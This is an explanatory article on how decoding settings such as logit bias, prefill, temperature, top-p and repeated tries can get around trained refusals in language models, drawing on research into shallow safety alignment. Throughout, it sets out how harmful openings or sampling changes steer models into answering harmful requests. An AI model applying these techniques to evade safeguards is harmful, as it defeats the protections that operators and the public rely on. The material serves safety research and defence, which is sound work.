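# Decoding controls and trained safeguards: which AI defences survive when users control how a model generates text

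## How does a language model choose each word, and which parts of that process can a user control?

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. It writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

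Developers try to stop models from helping with serious harm, such as an attack on a computer network, in two ways. They train the model to refuse, which changes its weights and therefore the probabilities it gives to tokens. They also add software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. But what the model writes also depends on decoding, the procedure that uses these probabilities to choose a sequence of tokens. Many APIs let customers adjust decoding, and doing so can sometimes produce a harmful answer from a model that would refuse under its usual settings. Whether a defence works therefore depends a lot on which parts of the process the user can control.

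### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer's program sends the message "Name a fruit." The serving stack, the software that handles requests, decoding, filters and logging, first turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that every chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and a chat is one such sequence. A chat template, a formatting rule specific to the model, adds markers that show who wrote each message. For most models, it also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

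The network reads this sequence and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software adjusts the scores, converts them to probabilities and picks one token. It then appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The operator's filters may then check the reply before the stack sends it.

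Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early choice shapes what follows. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, gives the probability of each token in a sample greeting. "Hello" had a probability of about 0.73 as the first token, and "Hi" about 0.27. After "Hello" and an exclamation mark, the next word had a probability above 0.9999. The whole nine-token greeting had a probability of about 0.67, and the first token accounts for more than three quarters of the uncertainty, measured in logarithms. A greeting is an easy case, but refusals seem to have a somewhat similar structure. Safety training often changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment.

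### From scores to probabilities

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a function called softmax. With the two adjustments that matter most for this subject, it reads:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{(u_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(u_j + b_j)/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the model's logit for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $b_i$ is the logit bias, a number the user can add to that token's score (zero by default). The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one.

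Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "apple", "pear" and "quince", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | apple | pear | quince |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no bias | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2, no bias | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T = 0.5, no bias | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1, bias of 2 on "quince" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Developers raise the temperature to flatten the distribution and get more varied text, or lower it to sharpen the distribution and get more consistent text. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so at any positive value "apple" stays more likely than "pear", and "pear" more likely than "quince". The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so serving software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

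Logit bias does change the order. In the table, it lifts "quince" from last place to a tie for first. The effect is easiest to see in a token's odds, which are its probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens. At $T = 1$, the odds of token $i$ are $e^{u_i + b_i}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all other tokens. A bias of $b$ on token $i$ alone doesn't change that sum, so it multiplies the odds by $e^b$. In the table, a bias of 2 raises the probability of "quince" from 0.09 to 0.42, and its odds rise from 0.099 to 0.73, a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.39.

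A token's odds grow exponentially with its bias, so a bias of 7 multiplies them by about 1,100. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and says that, in practice, the lowest bans the token and the highest makes the model select only that token. Developers ordinarily use biases to keep an unwanted word out of product descriptions or to limit a classifier to its labels. But a bias works the same way on every token, including one that would begin a refusal.

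### Cutting off the tail

Two further settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues made the case for removing them in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They generated 5,000 passages by each of several methods with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The text repeated the same phrase in a loop when the software searched for the most probable continuation, and became incoherent when the software drew from the full distribution. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough to be drawn fairly often. One odd token then makes the context worse for the tokens after it.

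Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they total one. Because $k$ is the same in every context, a small $k$ excludes good words after "Name a fruit", where dozens are reasonable, while a large $k$ includes bad words after "the capital of France is", where only one may be reasonable. The top-p set shrinks as the model becomes more confident and grows as it becomes less so, typically containing between one and about a thousand tokens. In the GPT-2 experiments, text generated with top-p came closest to human text on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model.

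In the fruit example, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps "apple" and "pear", which together hold 0.91. "Quince" drops to zero and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At $T = 2$ the same setting removes nothing, because the first two tokens hold only 0.81 between them. So the order of operations matters. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, documents its own order:

1. exclude every token outside an allowed list, if the request has one, along with any forbidden words;
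2. add the logit bias;
3. apply penalties that discourage repetition;
4. divide by the temperature;
5. apply top-k and top-p;
6. draw a token.

Bias is applied before temperature, so it multiplies a token's odds by $e^{b/T}$, which equals $e^b$ only at $T = 1$. It is also applied before the cut, so a user can make an unlikely token probable enough to survive. With $p = 0.8$ and a bias of 2 on "quince", "apple" and "quince" survive and "pear" is removed.

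Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, alongside the text. Developers use them to judge how confident a model is in a classification or to flag uncertain answers for review. OpenAI's sample greeting lists "Hello" at −0.317 and "Hi" at −1.319. At $T = 1$, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because the denominator cancels, so "Hello" scored about one point higher than "Hi". By default, vLLM computes log probabilities from the model's original scores, before applying any bias or temperature. Log probabilities don't change the output themselves, but they show a user how far a bias would have to move a token's score.

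### Writing part of the model's output

Other controls bypass the scores and fix some of the text directly. Prefill is text that the user supplies as the start of the model's reply. The template leaves the assistant's last message open, and the model continues from where the user stopped. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, for holding the model to a format such as JSON (a standard notation for structured data), and for keeping a character consistent in role-play. In an example from Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin name for ants, writes the reply up to the bracket before the letter, and caps the output at one token, so the model adds only the letter.

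Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning section before generation begins, so the model answers without working anything out first.

A fabricated turn is a complete earlier reply that the user writes in the model's name. Users can do this because many APIs keep no memory between requests, so the customer sends the whole conversation each time. Anthropic states that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, its family of models. Developers use this to restore saved conversations, trim long ones, or show the model a few invented examples of the answers they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, calls the technique full-turn prefill and describes the ordinary, partial-turn kind as more powerful. This is probably because a partial-turn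 prefill lets the user pick the first token of the new reply, which the model still picks itself after a fabricated turn.

With constrained decoding, the user specifies a form for the output and the software excludes every token that would break it. According to Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, a constraint engine works out before each draw which tokens could still lead to valid output and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those other tokens cannot be drawn. This is equivalent to an unlimited negative bias, recalculated at every step. The form may be a schema, which lists the fields the output must have, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for valid strings. One example in OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* has two grammars for the same database query, one for each of two dialects of the query language SQL, and the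 model writes a valid query in each.

This helps developers a great deal, because a program that reads the output never crashes on a missing bracket. But the constraint guarantees only the output's form, and OpenAI warns that a model forced far from its usual output can produce valid text that makes no sense. A mask doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining tokens, so if "apple" is excluded, "pear" has a probability of 0.73, even if it is a poor answer.

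This creates a problem for refusals, because an apology in plain English does not fit a schema for, say, a shipping address. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, its schema feature, it kept the model's ability to decline unsafe requests and added a separate refusal field to the response so that the customer's software can detect a refusal. Masking does not itself provide a way to refuse, so the operator has to build one.

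Forced tool use is related to prefill. A tool is a function in the developer's software, such as a weather lookup, that the model can call by writing its name and inputs. The model normally decides whether to call a tool, but a developer can require it to call one, or to call a specific one. Anthropic says its API enforces this by prefilling the assistant's message, so the model writes no prose before the call, even if the user asks for it.

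### Two kinds of safeguard

A trained safeguard is a tendency to refuse or avoid harm that is stored in the model's weights. Developers can make a model with or without it. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, for example, it evaluated versions with broad safety training and "helpful-only" versions without the training against harm. During generation, the safeguard gives high probabilities to tokens that lead to a refusal and low probabilities to tokens that lead to compliance with a harmful request. The model computes these probabilities with the same softmax it uses for all other tokens.

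A serving-layer safeguard is a check or restriction that the operator applies in the software that runs the model, outside the model's weights. It might be a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model, a filter on the finished text, or a limit on which decoding controls the API accepts.

OpenAI's API reports the model's own refusals separately from content filtering. A refusal written by the model appears in the refusal field. If OpenAI's content filters flag and remove some of the text, the response lists "content_filter" as the reason the output stopped. Customers can also request a serving-layer check in which a moderation model scores or blocks inputs and outputs.

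### Five levels of user control

How much a user can do to either kind of safeguard depends on access, which falls into five levels.

1. Text only. The user writes messages and the operator fixes everything else, as in an ordinary chat app.
2. Sampling settings. The user also sets temperature, top-p or top-k.
3. Token scores. The user can add a logit bias. Log probabilities belong here too, since they reveal the scores that a bias moves.
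4. Dictated output. The user fixes part of the reply through a prefill, a grammar or schema, or a forced tool call.
5. The whole stack and the weights. The user runs an open-weight model on their own machines and can rewrite any step above, delete the filters or retrain the model.

Fabricated turns are a borderline case. They attribute text to the model that it did not write, but they change only what the model reads, so they belong in level 1 on any API that accepts a conversation history. The levels are not strictly cumulative. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts forced tool calls but only the default temperature.

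The level describes a user's access, so the same model can be at several levels at once. The public API for Opus 4.6 does not accept partial-turn prefills, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Anthropic left the feature on for the automated auditor that tests the same weights, and instructed the grading model that behaviour after such a prefill does not present an opportunity for real-world misuse.

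How well a defence holds at each level depends on whether the user can switch it off or steer the model around it. Below level 5, nobody outside the company can switch off a trained safeguard, because they can't change the weights, but decoding can still pass over the tokens that the training favoured. An output filter reads the text after decoding has finished, so biases and prefills don't affect the filter itself. The user has to get harmful text past it, perhaps in wording that it fails to recognise. At level 5, the user can leave the filter out.

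### Measuring whether a defence holds

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that yield a harmful answer under attack. If a tester tries an attack on 200 such requests and gets 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on which requests are used, how many times each is tried, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, so rates from different experiments are rarely directly comparable.

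A low attack success rate is also easy to achieve, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also track over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing requests that are not, on balance, likely to cause harm if the model complies. A defence that halves the attack success rate but turns away a tenth of ordinary chemistry students may not be worth using.

Average scores can also hide how serious the harm is. Anthropic gives the example of two models that could get similar middling scores on its graded scale for cooperation with misuse: one offers detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time, and the other always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

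## Why do trained refusals depend on the first few words of a reply?

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually does so in its first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is a weakness, which they named shallow safety alignment. They found that safety training has much less effect on what the model writes if the reply doesn't begin with a refusal.

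The researchers studied two families of small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. Each family has a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model with added safety training. The researchers gave both kinds 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

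The researchers then started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. Without a phrase, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With four other phrases, the rates were between 2.7% and 16.4%. The Gemma chat model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time without a phrase, so on this test a short refusal phrase reduced Gemma's harmful answers about as much as safety training did.

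In ordinary writing, people who start by declining to do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern from its training text. Safety training can therefore score well by only making a few opening phrases more likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but finding out whether training uses it requires a direct comparison of chat and base models.

### Comparing a trained model with its base model

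The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are:

$$D_t = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chat model's probability for token $i$ at position $t$, and $q_i$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.0. If the chat model gives them 0.52 and 0.48, and the base model gives them 0.50 and 0.50, it is about 0.0008.

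Qi and colleagues measured this divergence along harmful answers. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards no longer worked. They then showed both models the instruction and the answer up to a given point, and compared the models' predictions for the next token. Comparisons later in the answer therefore test what safety training has changed once a harmful answer is under way. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards, when the chat model predicted much the same text as a model with no safety training.

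The effect on safety follows from how the probabilities combine. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens. If training lowers the probability of the first token to 0.001 and leaves the other two at 0.9 each, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But if the user supplies the first token, only the other two probabilities matter, and the model completes the answer with a probability of 0.81.

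Real models behaved roughly this way. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer to the Llama-2 chat model, the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens. Still, 43% of the answers were not harmful even after forty tokens, so either some protection lasts beyond the opening or some of the continuations were too poor to count as harmful.

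Prefill is the most direct way to change a reply's opening, but Qi and colleagues argued that other attacks exploit the same weakness. Some attackers use software to search for odd strings of text that make an agreeable opening more likely when added to a request. Retraining a model on harmful examples also changes the first few tokens of its replies more than later ones.

### Why training mostly changes the opening

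Developers usually train refusals in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model examples of good replies:

1. For each harmful request, someone writes a refusal.
2. At each position in that refusal, training raises the probability of the next token, given the request and the part of the refusal already written.
3. The model therefore learns how to begin a refusal and how to continue one. It never sees a reply that is already halfway through a harmful answer.

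People don't naturally write replies that start giving instructions for a crime and then refuse to continue, so the training examples leave out the situation that a prefill creates.

Training also makes larger updates for words the model considers unlikely. Under the standard training loss, the push on the correct token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a word near the end a probability of 0.95, because the rest of the sentence makes that word obvious, the push is 0.05. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this effect to explain shallow alignment. They call a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken "autoregressive consistency". They prove that if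 a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token after the first few, fine-tuning leaves its predictions at later positions close to the base model's.

Their measurements support a weaker version of this. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at roughly 0.5. At that level the push is still half its maximum, so updates from later tokens are smaller but don't disappear. For supervised fine-tuning, the missing examples seem to me the more basic problem, because even a strong push late in a refusal only teaches the model to finish refusing.

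In direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Lyu and colleagues showed that the same fading applies here, even though the rejected reply may be a full harmful answer, because the base model also finds the later tokens of such an answer easy to predict. The data may add to the problem, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes a preferred reply from a rejected one is often in the early tokens.

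*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens affect every later prediction, so many terms of the loss update the parameters that process them, while a late token contributes only its own term. This applies to any text a model learns from, so it can't by itself explain why refusals in particular depend on their first few words.

The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes its own replies, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Early on, the model learns to open with a refusal when a request is harmful. Replies that start harmfully then become so rare that training rarely gets to penalise them. If one reply in 10,000 starts harmfully, 100,000 replies give the model only ten chances to learn to switch to a refusal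 partway through.

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) gave each finished reply a harm score between 0 and 1 and defined $h_t$ as the expected score given the first $t$ tokens. Young proved that the training signal at position $t$ is the covariance between $h_t$ and the direction in which training can shift the probability of each candidate token. If every candidate leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position receives no signal.

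Suppose half of a model's replies open with a refusal and are harmless, while the other half open with agreement and are harmful. Expected harm, $h_t$, is 0.5 before the first token, becomes 0 or 1 after it, and then stays fixed, so all of the training signal falls on the first token. Young measures each position's influence by the expected squared change in $h_t$ there, and these values add up to the total variance in harm. In this example the variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from the first token.

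Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. This holds only if the first few tokens fully determine whether a reply is harmful. If some replies start out harmful but change course midway, later positions also receive some training signal, though a weak one when such replies are rare. The proof also assumes that harm is measured exactly, whereas real training relies on an imperfect scoring model.

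According to the theory, an update aimed at the first token also slightly changes predictions at later positions, because all positions share the same weights. Young expects these changes to be unrelated to harm. A chat model could therefore have a nonzero KL divergence from its base model late in a reply and still be no more likely to return to a refusal. To find out whether alignment is deep, testers have to begin replies with harmful text of various lengths and count how often the model then refuses.

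### What happens inside the model

A prefill can get a model to answer a harmful request even when its internal activations still indicate that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on four small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short, agreeable opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. Across the four models, the requests that were answered after such an opening had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on the probe, about as high as when the models refused.

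Part of this result is guaranteed, because the probe reads the activations at the end of the user's message and later text can't change them. The useful finding is that the models complied even though the requests were clearly harmful according to those activations.

Kwon then looked for the point where refusal fails within the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding the internal signal for harm back into the first half of this window restored refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the start restored 9%. The decision to refuse therefore seems to depend more on a short stretch of text than on one token. Some of the effect came from disruption alone, since random signals of the same size restored 14% of refusals in a closely related test, compared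 with 48% for the harm signal.

Kwon also tested why the opening has so much influence on the rest of the reply. Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens. When Kwon stopped the early part of the chat model's reply from attending to the supplied opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention was removed from other text instead, refusals were 1%. In the base model, which has no safety training, cutting attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting attention to other text left it at 64%. The opening therefore works largely through ordinary text continuation and doesn't need to switch off a special safety mechanism. Safety training had a smaller effect. After attention to the opening was cut, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

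These results may not carry over fully to large models. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two small models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, the opening reduced refusals less, from 98% to 24%, and cutting attention did not clearly restore them.

Prefill forces the opening, so it can't show whether openings matter as much when the user controls only the text of the request. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, studied that case. They ran three text-only attacks on four chat models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination, and recorded the logits at every step. Their measure is the average logit of a list of compliant words minus the average logit of a list of refusal words:

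$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A negative margin means that refusal words score higher. In one example, refusal words first scored higher at the fifth token when an attack failed, but only at the 42nd when a different attack on the same model and request succeeded. Across all 720 replies, the average margin over the first five tokens ranked a successful attack above a failed one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A plain search for refusal phrases reached 75%, so the scores add little accuracy, but they show that the outcome is often visible within the first few tokens.

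Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this pattern well. Under one attack, the early scores predicted outcomes barely better than chance, and under the other two they moved in the wrong direction relative to an internal measure of refusal. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed list of English words, which may miss how Qwen expresses a refusal. The study is also observational, so it can't show that the early tokens cause the outcome; Kwon's interventions are better evidence of that.

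### Does the diagnosis hold for newer models?

If alignment is shallow, a newer model should also stop refusing once a harmful reply is under way. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found this in models from several developers, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful reply were supplied. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly, but it was also below 25% after 100 tokens. These rates are based on refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so, unlike in the Llama-2 experiment, a model that drifted into harmless text would also count as failing.

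Depth explains only part of this dependence. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a while and then interrupted it with a short harmful passage. Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time, whereas the refusal should have held if only the opening mattered. This fits Kwon's finding about ordinary text continuation: a model tends to carry on with whatever the recent text has started, and the opening matters so much because it usually sets the direction.

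Reasoning models complicate this further because their first tokens are part of the reasoning, not the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each piece. In all four models they tested, answers based on the same reasoning agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only the request. The decision to refuse therefore forms at least partly during the reasoning.

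The researchers regenerated replies from successive points in the reasoning to find where whether the model would comply was settled, using the requests where the outcome varied most. In a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome, so the dependence on an opening had moved from the answer to the reasoning. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually.

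Refusal can also weaken at the end of a model's reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track how strongly a model's activations pointed towards refusal. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the signal stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped sharply. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and disabling 3% of them brought attack success rates below 10%. This looks more like active suppression than the passive continuation Kwon found, but no one had supplied the start of the reply in these cases, so the two failures may have different causes.

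Depth can also refer to the layers of the network that process each token, and training on reasoning changes refusals there too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models on refusals with and without written reasoning. In two of them, reasoning made the refusal signal build up gradually across the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle. But spreading the signal out didn't make the models the hardest to attack. One set of adversarial requests succeeded 45.3% of the time against the Llama model trained with reasoning, compared with 21.8% against a version trained on preferences without reasoning. None of these attacks involved a prefill, so the results provide little evidence about how long a refusal would hold once a harmful reply had started.

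*ShallowDefend* (2026) tests the effect of position more directly. Its model writes an assessment of the request, commits to a decision and only then replies. The KL divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. This fits Young's theory, which predicts that training acts wherever the text determines whether the reply will be harmful. The model still depends heavily on the decision, however. By overwriting it, the researchers could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had made the text after the decision somewhat harder to redirect.

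## How much do sampling settings, repeated tries and faster decoding weaken refusals?

Many APIs let customers change how random a model's output is, and anyone can send the same request repeatedly. Neither lets the user write part of the reply, so the model still has to generate a harmful opening itself. This may occasionally happen if safety training has made that opening unlikely but not impossible. More randomness can make it more likely, and repeated requests give the user more chances to get it. Operators can also weaken refusals by accident when they speed up a model by having a smaller one generate some of its words.

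### How temperature changes an unlikely opening

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and complying has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises the odds of complying to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 2$ the odds of complying are the square root of 1/99, or about 0.10, so the probability of complying is about 9%, up from 1% at $T = 1$. The chance of a harmful answer rises by a similar factor, because the first few tokens tend to set the direction of the reply.

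Top-p can cancel this effect by removing the unlikely opening before sampling. The table covers software that applies temperature before top-p, as vLLM does.

| Temperature | Chance of complying, no top-p | Chance of complying, top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

At temperatures up to 1.5, the refusing opening has a probability above 0.95, so top-p discards the other opening. At a temperature of 2, the refusing opening's probability is only 0.91, so top-p keeps both. The same top-p setting can therefore guarantee a refusal at one temperature and have no effect at a higher one. With only two openings, top-k has an effect only when $k$ is 1.

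Raising the temperature can also make refusals more likely. If a model has a 90% chance of complying, doubling the temperature lowers that chance to 75%, because a higher temperature moves any two-way choice closer to even. The effect should therefore depend on how often the model already refuses.

### Why experiments disagree about temperature

In *S-EVAL* (2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen and Llama-2 families of chat models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They found that safety fell as temperature and top-p rose. As top-k rose, safety fell at first and then levelled off. But they scored only the requests that each model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so every model started with a perfect score that randomness could only lower.

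*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in six models, using all 440 of its unsafe requests, and found little difference in how often the models complied. Four complied slightly more often at 0 and two slightly less often, and the largest gap was five percentage points.

These results are compatible. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 70 harmful requests and a 90% chance of answering each of another 30. With greedy decoding, it refuses all 70 and answers all 30, a compliance rate of 30%. With sampling, it answers an average of 3.5 of the 70 and 27 of the 30, a rate of 30.5%. The overall rate barely changes, even though the model now sometimes answers the 70 requests it refused under greedy decoding. S-Eval's design would keep only those 70, so it would show safety falling from 100% to 95%.

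A temperature of 0.7 still makes rare openings less likely than they are in the model's own distribution. In the two-opening example, it cuts the chance of complying from 1% to 0.14%. SORRY-Bench therefore didn't test temperatures above 1, which make rare openings more likely.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested higher temperatures on two small reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Safety declined as temperature rose, while top-p and top-k had no significant effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests with five safe replies out of five fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. This share can fall even if the average reply is no more dangerous, because sampling produces five different replies that must all be safe. At a temperature of zero, all five should be the same, so a request passes if one is safe.

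Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the SORRY-Bench requests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, before and after further training on harmless instructions. The Llama-based models always complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

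Even the Llama result is uncertain. The researchers trained five copies of each model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the data and other chance details. The ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped a lot, so a team that trained only one copy could have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of requests and another with 82%. The two-opening arithmetic also doesn't explain the Llama result well, since it predicts that a model that usually complies will comply less as the temperature rises. But a full reply involves hundreds of draws, and a model can change course at any of them.

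The arithmetic is more favourable for models that usually refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PreSafe, a method that trains reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. In the two models tested at different settings, attack success rates rose with temperature and, more mildly, with top-p and top-k. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the rate rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. These results come from only two models, both trained with PreSafe, so they don't establish how large the effect is in general.

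These studies suggest that changing the temperature modestly weakens refusals in models that usually refuse, and has a larger effect when the request is already disguised. All of the studies used open-weight models, most of which were small, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in the largest commercial models. Some providers have since removed the temperature setting, but users can still repeat a request.

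### Repeated tries

Suppose each try has a probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, and the tries are independent. One try is safe with probability $1-p$, so $n$ tries are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A user needs only one success, so a 99% refusal rate offers little protection against someone who can automate requests and recognise a useful answer. Raising the temperature reduces the number of tries needed. If it raises $p$ from 1% to 9.1%, as in the earlier example, ten tries succeed 62% of the time, almost as often as 100 tries at the lower temperature.

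Repeated tries are independent only if decoding involves some randomness. Under greedy decoding, the same request should get the same reply every time, so repeating it doesn't help unless the user rewords it. An operator may also notice hundreds of near-identical requests and block the account.

The formula holds for a single request but can mislead when $p$ is an average over many. Data from Jiang and colleagues show how large the error can be. They generated five replies to each of 60 harmful requests from StrongReject, a standard test set, and recorded the average share of safe replies and the share of requests for which all five replies were safe. The third column below shows the formula's result when applied to the average, as if every request were equally risky.

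| Model | Unsafe replies, on average | At least one unsafe in five, predicted | At least one unsafe in five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 12.0% | 47.2% | 23.3% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 27.3% | 79.7% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.7% | 99.5% | 85.0% |

The prediction is too high every time because requests differ in how often they get an unsafe reply. Some almost always get one, so further tries add little, and others almost never do. For Gemini, the observed figure is about half the prediction, which suggests that a few requests produced most of the unsafe replies.

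Repetition is still just as much of a problem, because attackers don't choose requests at random. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each of the 100 requests in a test has a 1% chance of success, so 100 tries at each would succeed on about 63 of them. It could also mean that one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. A model with the second pattern is safer overall, unless that one request is far more dangerous than the others.

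### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent tries and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make it less likely still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To find the limit for any number of tries, set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

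$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

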